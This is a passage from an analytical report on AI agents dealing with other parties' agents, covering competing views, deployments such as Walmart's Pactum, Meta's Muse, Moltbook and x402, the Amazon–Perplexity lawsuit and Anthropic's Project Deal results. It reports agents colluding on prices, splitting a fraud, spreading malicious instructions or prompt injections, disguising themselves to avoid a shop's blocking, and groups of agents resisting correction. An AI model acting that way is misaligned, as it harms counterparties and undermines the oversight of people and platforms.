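Hammond and colleagues expect better models to solve much of the miscoordination, since better models communicate better. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which greater capability could make worse. A bargaining failure like the one above comes from the agents' incentives, which more skill does not remove.

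The report also lists seven risk factors, which can lead to more than one of the failure modes. The examples are invented, except for the textbook.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example among trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and have reasons to hide them | A seller's agent knows of a fault that the buyer's agent cannot see |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group | A false claim about a product passes from agent to agent |
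| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favours bad behaviour | Users keep switching to whichever agent bluffs best |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in feedback loops | In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that are too believable | A hotel's agent cannot prove that it will hold a room |
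| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several agents each carry out a harmless-looking part of a fraud |
| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents opens new routes for attack | An agent passes a malicious instruction to every agent it deals with |

Two publications from August 2026 extended the argument. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous behaviour, concluded that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." One of its reasons is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, whereas people would make many different ones. A mistake that would be tolerable in one agent can make the whole system fail if every agent makes it at once.

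Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to a group. For example, agents that would each accept correction may not accept it as a group. He also sees a problem with fixing agents one at a time. Training them to defer readily to other agents could encourage collusion, while training them to resist exploitation could make them hold more firmly to their current goals, and so be harder to correct and quicker to fight. If he is right, how much an agent should resist others depends on which agents it will deal with.

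Reid and colleagues support part of this. Their guide covers only agents controlled by one organisation, but they still warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." They expect new strategic risks when the agents have separate owners.

One reply to the story of the automated companies is that a firm facing competition will probably release a system once it is reliable enough to give the firm's own stakeholders an advantage. That may be a much lower standard than an economy full of such systems would need, and no firm gains by being the only one to wait.

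People who hold this view acknowledge that little has happened so far. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that most of the risks they described had not yet emerged, and said they had almost entirely neglected the benefits. Anderson calls some of his claims speculative.

### The institutional view

On the institutional view, AI agents have begun to enter markets before anyone has built equivalents of the safeguards that apply to human agents. A human estate agent, for example, works under contract law, often needs a licence and has a reputation to protect. Clients and the people on the other side of the deal rely on these safeguards as well as on the agent's character.

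Anthropic's researchers likewise observe that people have developed ways to handle doubtful information. The risk to reputation discourages manipulation, and courts discount the testimony of interested parties while still protecting a lone witness. These arrangements change incentives so that misplaced trust gets caught and corrected, rather than making anyone a better judge of the truth. But AI agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

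*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the view. The paper distinguishes changes to an AI system itself, such as training it to follow instructions, from "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with the world. It compares this to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, but infrastructure such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras would still be worth having in a country with excellent drivers.

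One argument for infrastructure is that a hotel can train its own agent, or buy a better one, but cannot train its guests' agents or check how carefully someone else trained them. Chan and colleagues point out that it has been hard to make models withstand deliberate attack, so companies may want other assurances before they let agents do valuable work. These could include certificates, insurance and proof of identity.

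"Infrastructure for AI Agents" groups agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution links actions and properties to a specific agent, its user or someone else. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their counterparties. Response infrastructure helps people detect and remedy harmful actions.

Chan and colleagues put attribution first because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued or fined, so somebody else has to answer for it. They propose identity binding, which means confirming who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a number plate does for a car. The identity need not be public, and an intermediary could hold it until there was a reason to reveal it. Identity binding could help to show that an agent had made a contract for a particular principal. It might also make strangers more willing to deal, much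 as checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps.

Infrastructure of this kind could also protect people with weaker agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a strong agent may find it easier to manipulate a weak one, and that the weak agent's user might want it to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. For that, she would need a trustworthy certificate of what the other agent can do, which she could not get by making her own agent more loyal.

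Existing law leaves gaps in liability for harm caused by agents. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or should have expected, both may escape liability. Few court decisions address what developers and users should expect. When several agents contribute to the harm, a court must also divide responsibility among the people behind them, though existing legal doctrines could help with that.

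*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the most agreement on attribution, increasingly through identity credentials made for agents, and finds that methods for detecting and remedying harm are much less mature. Attribution still needs work, however. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing an agent to its owner as a newly emerging problem and proposes a method for cases where the owner is trying to avoid discovery.

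Chan and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can fail. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Identity binding carries risks for whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. Many of the proposals are also useless until most people adopt them, since a certificate has no value to a shop that cannot read it. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build the infrastructure that earns them money, such as communication protocols, and to underinvest in tools such as incident reporting.

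### Where the views agree

Under all three views, agents need to be loyal and competent. Chan and colleagues describe their infrastructure as often complementary to work on the agents themselves, and Hammond and colleagues say that the safety of a single advanced system is far from solved. The views differ on which problems remain even when an agent is faithful.

All three also mostly assume that each party will keep its own agent. Hammond and colleagues do consider a single agent that acts for several principals, but they regard it as a partial solution because someone would still have to decide how that agent should weigh its principals' conflicting wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the same difficulty open when they suggested a robot that would serve a whole group.

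The interaction and institutional views are the closest of the three. People who hold either view agree that faithful agents can fail together, and Hammond and colleagues include infrastructure among their remedies. Those who start from interactions put more weight on testing agents in groups and training them to cooperate, while those who start from institutions put more weight on rules that work even when agents are selfish, badly trained or built by strangers. Anthropic's researchers want both approaches, with training environments that put social pressure on agents and social systems redesigned for participants that can copy themselves.

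Few dispute the state of the evidence. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described advanced multi-agent systems as rare, and eighteen months later Anthropic wrote that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy".

### The four questions on which they part

Hardly anyone has written these disagreements down as forecasts, so the predictions in the table are what each argument implies.

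| Question | Faithful-agent view | Interaction view | Institutional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much dealing between different parties' agents takes place? | Little so far; most agents use ordinary websites and deal with humans | Little so far, but growth could be fast, and new risks will appear as it comes | Most of it on platforms that can identify agents and settle disputes; little on the open web |
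| Does loyalty secure a good deal? | Yes, if the agent is also competent; bad deals become rarer as models improve | Not reliably; the result depends on the other agent's strength and on what each side hides | It depends on the market's rules on disclosure, certification and redress |
| Does an agent stay loyal under the other side's influence? | Increasingly, as developers teach agents whose instructions count | Only for a time, since the other side adapts to each defence | Never with certainty, so outside limits must contain the damage |
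| Can loyal agents jointly produce a bad result? | Seldom; most apparent cases will turn out to involve an agent that misread its principal | Yes, with no faulty agent, and stronger models may make it worse | Yes, where rules are missing; the same agents do better under good rules |

The urgency of the other questions depends on how much agents deal with each other. If nearly every shopping agent ends up at an ordinary checkout page, the faithful-agent view covers most of what happens, and the other two views concern the future. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a projection that the number of agents worldwide will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2036, but that total includes agents that never deal with a counterparty, such as one that sorts a person's email. A count of completed deals between agents acting for different principals would be more useful. Where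 those deals take place also matters. If agents were already trading freely with strangers that nobody could identify, the institutional view would have overestimated how much accountability people need before they will deal.

Comparing weak and strong agents gives the most informative evidence on the quality of deals. Suppose users with weaker agents get worse prices, even though the agents follow their instructions equally well. Someone who holds the faithful-agent view could blame the weaker agents' lack of competence and expect better models to fix it, though the other side can buy the better model too. Hammond and colleagues worry that people who can afford stronger agents, or more of them, could regularly get the better of those who cannot. It would favour the interaction view if the gap in results persists as all the models improve, and the institutional view if the gap closes when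 a marketplace changes its rules but not the agents.

How well agents can be protected from influence depends on whether manipulation is a defect or a contest. If it is a defect, like a bug, the rate at which agents give in should fall with each generation and stay down. If it is a contest, a low rate in a test may mean only that the test used old attacks. Hammond and colleagues note that there could be large rewards for deploying agents that learn another agent's weaknesses through repeated dealings. A hotel chain could do this, but an occasional guest could not. Either way, people who hold the institutional view would rather have a $200 limit enforced by ordinary code, as in AP2, than an agent that has so far resisted every attempt to talk it into spending $300.

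The last question is the hardest to test, because a result can be bad in different ways. One approach is to show each principal a full record of what her own agent did and ask whether she has any complaint. In the software experiment, the owners would presumably object to the sabotage, and the faithful-agent view would explain the failure. In the invented bike sale that fell through at $75, the seller would have no reason to object, because her agent made the best offer it could with what it knew. If sellers' agents collude to keep prices high, the sellers may be delighted, and the people with a complaint are the buyers, who were never those agents' principals. A one-overseer definition of alignment doesn't cover that complaint. Christiano could reply that he never meant it to, and that competition law exists for that purpose. Supporters of the institutional view also start from that point,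 but they worry that the law was written for people.

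## How much dealing between different parties' agents takes place?

Nobody publishes a count of completed deals between agents acting for different parties. Companies and analysts publish other numbers, such as suppliers contacted, apps downloaded, accounts registered and payments sent, but these don't by themselves show that agents are trading with each other. To interpret them, it helps to know whether both sides use agents, whether those agents act for different parties, whether real money or property is at stake, and whether a human approves the result.

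In the invented shoe purchase, the answer to the first three questions was yes, and the user approved a limit in advance but not the final price. If the shop had used an ordinary checkout page, the answer to the first question would have been no, even though her agent would have bought similar shoes for a similar amount.

### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart was using software to bargain with suppliers before any of the agent protocols existed. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Paying human buyers to bargain with these small suppliers would have cost more than the better terms were worth. Walmart gave the work to a text chatbot built by Pactum, an Estonian company. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022), published in Harvard Business Review, describes the results.

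The project started with a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, which covered 89 suppliers and five buyers. According to the trade conference ProcureCon Supply Chain, the suppliers provided things that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. That is about 57 deals if the percentage refers to the 89 suppliers, or 64 if it refers to the 100 that Walmart seems to have invited.

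Walmart then improved the chatbot's scripts and extended it to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By November 2022, Van Hoek and colleagues reported, it had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers approached, with average savings of 3%. The claim that AI handles "68% of supplier negotiations" comes from misreading this figure, which is the success rate among suppliers that Walmart chose to approach. It does not show how many deals the chatbot closed or what share of Walmart's negotiations it conducted. The article also came out three weeks before ChatGPT, so the figure is not evidence about agents built on today's language models.

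An anonymous web page, *Walmart AI automated vendor negotiation machine*, gives 68% as the success rate for Walmart's 2026 financial year and adds that the system negotiates with more than 2,000 suppliers at once. The 2022 figure was also 68%, which suggests that the page's figure was copied from it. Better evidence that the deployment continues comes from Procurement Magazine (2026), which reported in July that Walmart uses Pactum for payment terms and price discounts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) likewise describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators "at scale", a phrase that doesn't specify how much they use them.

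Companies differ in how much they leave to the software. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics, a human expert at the shipping company Maersk approves the final agreement. Walmart's system can settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

These negotiations involve real money and conflicting interests, but the supplier has usually been a person typing replies. The Harvard Business Review article describes a chatbot that negotiates with "human suppliers". Some of those people may now be pasting Walmart's offers into an AI model and sending back what it writes, which would be close to dealing between two parties' agents, and Walmart might not be able to tell.

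Suppliers' willingness to take part is also uncertain. Pactum's *Capture savings* claims that in a Walmart campaign to standardise payment terms, 82% of suppliers preferred Pactum to a human negotiator. But Pactum sells the product, and a supplier may hesitate to criticise a system that belongs to its largest customer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* found that new suppliers often suspect they have no real chance of winning the business and that the buyer is running automated negotiations only to push down its existing suppliers' prices.

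### Personal agents that ring customer service

Meta and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, both launched new personal agents for consumers in September 2026. Meta's Muse came out early in the month, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an agent that "books, buys and negotiates". OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that personal agents in the United States already negotiate their users' bills with companies' customer service departments.

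Muse can do this by telephone. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*, the user names a task, and Muse works out which business to call, finds the number and chooses which of the user's details to mention. It then dials, gets through the menus and waits on hold. One advertised use is reaching a human representative at a company that bills the user, though the user may still be the one who argues with the representative.

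Meta opened Muse's calling feature to all paying subscribers on 12 November, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). Subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month, and Muse can call only businesses in the United States. Meta is also aiming at larger disputes. In October it introduced new models that it said could help with insurance claims, among other tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Sends Its AI Agent After Denied Insurance Claims*.

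Even the caller has not always been an AI agent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, relays a Reuters finding, based on internal posts, that contractors placed some of the calls users made through Muse as part of a test. A count of Muse's calls would therefore overstate how many an AI made, unless Meta counted the contractors' calls separately.

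OpenAI's dots mostly work through websites and apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced wider sales on 2 December, says a dot can notice a rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. If the price of a television the user has just bought drops by $300, the dot can check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once she approves. It can make purchases with a digital wallet, but the user reviews and approves each one. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that when a dot has no task, it does background research and can only read. It therefore can't message a company on its own initiative.

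These live products handle real bills, and the agent and the company clearly have different interests. But a call from Muse may reach a recorded menu, a human or an AI system that the company uses for customer service. Only the last would be dealing between two parties' agents, and neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published how often it happens.

The available numbers measure interest in the products. The Indian Express cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in the first two weeks. A person who downloads Muse may never ask it to contest a bill. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) cites research by the company's own data arm that found 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. These consumers were predicting their own behavior, and the article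 distinguishes this kind of browsing from letting an agent make the final choice.

### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site on which AI agents post and comment while humans watch. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents, far more than anyone had previously put in contact with other people's agents. Some agents wrote about founding religions or escaping human control, and these posts spread widely.

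The cloud security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone who knew where to look. It held private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million access tokens that an outsider could have used to take over agents' accounts. An outsider could also change existing posts, so a prompt injection added to one post could have targeted thousands of agents. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

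The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person with a simple script could post as one.

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, estimated how many of the agents acted on their own. Most ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who keeps stepping in will make the intervals uneven. By this measure, 15.3% of the active agents looked autonomous and 54.8% looked influenced by humans, with the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is only indirect evidence, since an agent may post irregularly without human intervention, but the result makes it hard to treat the number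 of accounts as the number of independent agents.

Agents on Moltbook also mostly talked and rarely had purchases to settle. The site therefore provides better evidence about security when agents read messages from strangers' agents than about trade between them. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and Schlicht now works in Meta's AI division.

### Marketplaces and x402 payments

The phrase "agent marketplace" usually means a shop that sells agents. Amazon's cloud division opened one for companies in July 2025, listing AI agents alongside other business software. An agent sold there may never deal with another company's agent.

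A smaller group of marketplaces lets agents hire each other. On the one run by Virtuals Protocol, a cryptocurrency project, an agent can ask another for a service such as research or trading, agree on terms and put the payment in escrow, where a neutral program holds it until the work is done. This is live two-sided dealing if the agents have different owners. But the public record shows only digital wallets, and one person can own many, so readers can't tell from the number of transactions how many were between different owners.

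The same difficulty affects x402, a protocol for making small payments within web requests. Coinbase said in December 2025 that x402 had processed more than 100 million payments. Part of the early growth came from a craze that October for PING, a novelty crypto token that people could create by sending x402 payments. Those payments were real, but they came from people using software to speculate and had little to do with agents buying services.

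In March 2026 CoinDesk reported that Artemis, a blockchain analytics company, had counted about 131,000 x402 payments a day, worth around $28,000 in total, or roughly 20 cents each. Artemis judged that about half of the transactions were artificial, including wash trading, in which someone pays themselves to make a service look busy. At that rate, x402 payments would total about $10 million a year, including the artificial transactions. Even genuine x402 payments typically go from a program to a server that charges a fixed price, with no negotiation.

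### The four questions applied

The table also includes the company experiment Project Deal and a competition at MIT in which AI agents held more than 180,000 practice negotiations.

| Deployment | Agent on both sides? | Different principals? | Real money or property? | Does a human approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart and Pactum (live) | Usually not; the supplier is a person | Yes | Yes | The supplier does; Walmart's staff do not for some replenishment terms |
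| Muse's phone calls (live) | Seldom known; calls reach menus and people | Yes | Yes, when a bill or booking is involved | The user assigns the call |
| Purchases by OpenAI's dots (live) | Usually not; the dot uses a website or app | Yes | Yes | Yes, every purchase |
| Comet on Amazon (live) | No; the agent uses a website | Yes | Yes | The user gives the instruction |
| Moltbook (live) | In name, though some accounts may be people | Often, but many agents share an owner | Seldom | No |
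| Virtuals' marketplace (live) | Yes | Hard to verify | Yes | Not necessarily |
| x402 payments (live) | Usually not; a program pays a server | Not in wash trades | Yes, mostly cents | Not necessarily |
| Project Deal (company experiment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not before the deal |
| MIT competition (simulation) | Yes | Yes, the people who designed the agents | No | No |

Only Project Deal has a clear yes in the first three columns, and it was a market among 69 colleagues in one office.

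### Why a shop might keep agents out

Comet, in the fourth row, is a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. It doesn't deal with another agent there, since it reads and clicks the same pages as a human shopper. Amazon's attempt to stop it is still the best evidence of what limits dealing between agents, because a shop won't negotiate with buyers' agents if it refuses to let them in.

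Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label Comet's web requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser while its agent entered private customer accounts. Amazon also said that the system created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

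Perplexity instead says Amazon wants to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows its customers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

The suit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The legal question was whether Comet could enter users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. She relied on an earlier case, Power Ventures, in which a company kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they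 had collected, according to Mondaq. The appeals court soon suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The court reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, through her own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent.

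The ruling fits the one-overseer picture, since the court treated the agent as an extension of the person who instructs it. But the court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that this could leave users themselves legally exposed. He also thinks courts may look more closely at how much an agent's supplier helps, and may treat a supplier that does too much as the one responsible.

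Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so the outcome could be different for phones if Perplexity's servers do more of the work there. The case has not reached a final judgment, and the August ruling lets Comet keep shopping on Amazon in the meantime.

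Amazon asked Meta to stop its agent, Muse, from accessing Amazon. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September without waiting for a court ruling. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords.

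Both disputes involve an agent that did not announce itself. An identification scheme such as Visa's could address this, but it would also let a shop turn all agents away. Amazon says that services like Muse should operate openly and respect a seller's decision about whether to take part. If Perplexity or Meta identified their agents, they could lose access to the largest online shop in the United States. The institutional view predicts that dealing will gather on platforms that can identify agents. That may be right, but only where the platform's owner wants the agents' business.

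Some sellers cooperate with buyers' agents. OpenAI lists Walmart, Best Buy and Instacart among the companies it is working with so that a user can ask her dot to order from them. Agents that telephone businesses meet more resistance. Tom's Guide reports that many businesses hang up on Muse because they are tired of bots and worried about spam.

### What the numbers support at the end of 2026

| Published figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
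|---|---|---|
| 68% | Article on Walmart's project, 2022 | Suppliers approached that agreed to a deal |
| 82% | Pactum's claim | Suppliers in one Walmart campaign who preferred the software to a human |
| 2.8 million | Sensor Tower's estimate, 2026 | Downloads of Muse in two weeks |
| 1.5 million | Moltbook's database, early 2026 | Registered accounts, with about 17,000 owners |
| Over 100 million | Coinbase's claim, December 2025 | x402 payments of every kind |
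| $28,000 a day | Artemis's measurement, March 2026 | Value of x402 payments, including artificial ones |
| 62% | Consumer survey, 2026 | Americans who expect to shop with agents within two years |

None of these figures counts deals between different parties' agents. The evidence suggests that agents acting for one side are in wide commercial use and deal mostly with humans, websites and payment servers. Live bargaining between two parties' agents occurs, at least on crypto marketplaces, but no reliable figure shows that it is common. It could be more common than it looks, because the figures would not include a supplier or customer service department that uses AI without disclosing it.

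For now, this favours the faithful-agent view's account of where agents spend their time. We can't tell much from it about how fast that could change, because Muse and dots both date only from September and a few months of downloads are not enough to establish a trend in deals.

Several companies probably have data that could answer much of this question. Walmart or Pactum could publish the number of suppliers approached and deals closed each year, with an estimate of how many suppliers responded through an AI. Meta and OpenAI could report how many bills their agents contested, how many were reduced, and how often the agents dealt with another AI. For x402 and the crypto marketplaces, the useful figure would be payments between wallets verified to have different owners.

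Card networks that register agents, as Mastercard does, are well placed to count purchases made by buyers' agents. But a payment record doesn't show whether the shop's price came from a fixed list or from a sales agent, so shops would have to report that themselves.

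## Does a loyal agent get its user a good deal?

An agent can do everything its user asks and still get a poor price. The user may never find out, because she sees the deal her agent made but not the one a better agent would have made. Anthropic could compare the two in Project Deal because it ran the same market four times, with the same people and belongings, and gave some of them a weaker model in two of the runs.

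### Four copies of one market

The 69 employees who took part each had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid them this afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions.

In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could watch Runs A and B in Slack, but they did not know which run was real or how the runs differed.

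In Run A, the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Run A used only Opus, so the comparison between stronger and weaker models depends on Runs B and C. Nobody exchanged anything based on those two runs, so no employee actually lost money to a colleague with a better agent.

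The comparison is useful because people were assigned models at random. In an ordinary market, people who pay for a stronger model might also own better things or care more about prices, which would affect their results too. The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as unlikely to be luck.

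| What Anthropic measured | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price for a seller, same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price for a buyer, same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The two price estimates rely on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. A simpler check gives a similar answer: 44 items sold in both mixed runs, once with Opus as the seller and once with Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. For one of these items, a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked for $40 and sold it for $35.

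The sample was small, and all the participants worked for one AI company, volunteered and traded with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic supplied the money and did not make the market especially competitive. It expects agents to face very different incentives once they deal with corporations. Every agent was a Claude model, so the experiment did not test how a Claude agent fares against another company's model.

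### What $2.45 means

Anthropic also published simple averages, in which Opus sellers got $24.18 when the buyer's agent ran on Haiku and $18.63 when it ran on Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table. But the two averages cover different goods, so the gap doesn't isolate the cost of shopping with a weaker model.

An invented market shows how this can mislead. Suppose it sells only board games and lamps. A buyer with Opus pays $10 for a game and $40 for a lamp, and a buyer with Haiku pays $2.45 more for either. Out of every ten purchases, Opus buyers take seven games and three lamps, while Haiku buyers take six games and four lamps. Their average prices are

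$$\text{Opus: } \frac{7 \times 10 + 3 \times 40}{10} = 19.00 \qquad \text{Haiku: } \frac{6 \times 12.45 + 4 \times 42.45}{10} = 24.45$$

The gap is $5.45, close to the real gap, but only $2.45 of it comes from worse bargaining. The other $3 comes from one extra lamp. Comparing each item's price only with the same item's price in another run removes this problem.

The adjusted figure averages over all sellers, so a Haiku buyer may lose more than $2.45 when the seller has Opus and less when the seller has Haiku. Anthropic also points out that the models were assigned at random, but which deals went through was not random. If Opus agents were better at spotting promising deals, the estimate may overstate how much better they bargained.

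Still, $2.45 is a lot in this market. It is about a fifth of the median price across all four runs, $12, and about an eighth of the mean, $20.05, which a few expensive items pulled up. The average participant in the real run made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales. Someone represented by Haiku who traded that much would have lost roughly $14 on prices alone, and would probably have made fewer deals as well.

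### Whether people notice, and whether they can ask for better

After the market closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model got worse deals without seeming to notice.

The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence for the price gap. If the fairness scale ran from favouring the buyer to favouring the seller, opposite ratings would cancel out, and the average could be near 4 even if many people saw unfairness. The ranking exercise is more informative. Participants ranked the bundles of goods from the four runs by preference, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle.

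The 17 to 11 split could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if two-thirds of all users would prefer their Opus bundle, a sample of this size would produce a significant result less than half the time.

On the other hand, participants had an advantage over ordinary users because they saw all four sets of results. Rowan could see that the same bike had cost $65 in one run and $38 in another, whereas a user who had only ever had one agent would know only the price she paid.

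In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain harder, as a user with a weaker model might, made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, also well within chance, and aggressive sellers were no more likely to find a buyer.

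Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring their instructions, since Rowan's agent stayed in character as a cowboy. But nobody assigned the tactics at random, so people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension between its findings and research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that users' prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

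### The book exchange

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later book swap among 201 employees that tested the effect of instructions more directly. Each employee brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Enterprise DNA reported 205 market experiments in a news item.

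The re-runs were simulations, and people did not take home a different book after each one. Their advantage is that the people and books stayed the same while the agents changed. Anthropic found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's that a user cannot easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

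However, the market fell short mostly because agents did not know enough about the people they represented, not because they bargained badly. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood that person. On average, the agent put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as its person, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and reports that the agents traded well.

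An agent that doesn't know enough about what its user wants may win every negotiation and still buy a book the user doesn't want. Similarly, the agent of the man with two snowboards was right about his taste but hadn't been told what he already owned. Both agents would still be aligned in Christiano's sense, like the AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Interviewing these users for longer might help them more than giving them agents that negotiate better.

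### Nine models haggle over cars and houses

Anthropic's experiments compared its own models trading cheap second-hand goods. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger purchases with nine models: five from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters). Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

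The goods were 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent had the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent was told to get the lowest price it could within a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree. Testing 81 pairings with five budgets per product produced about 20,000 negotiations.

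To see how much money a mismatch between models costs, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing below.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
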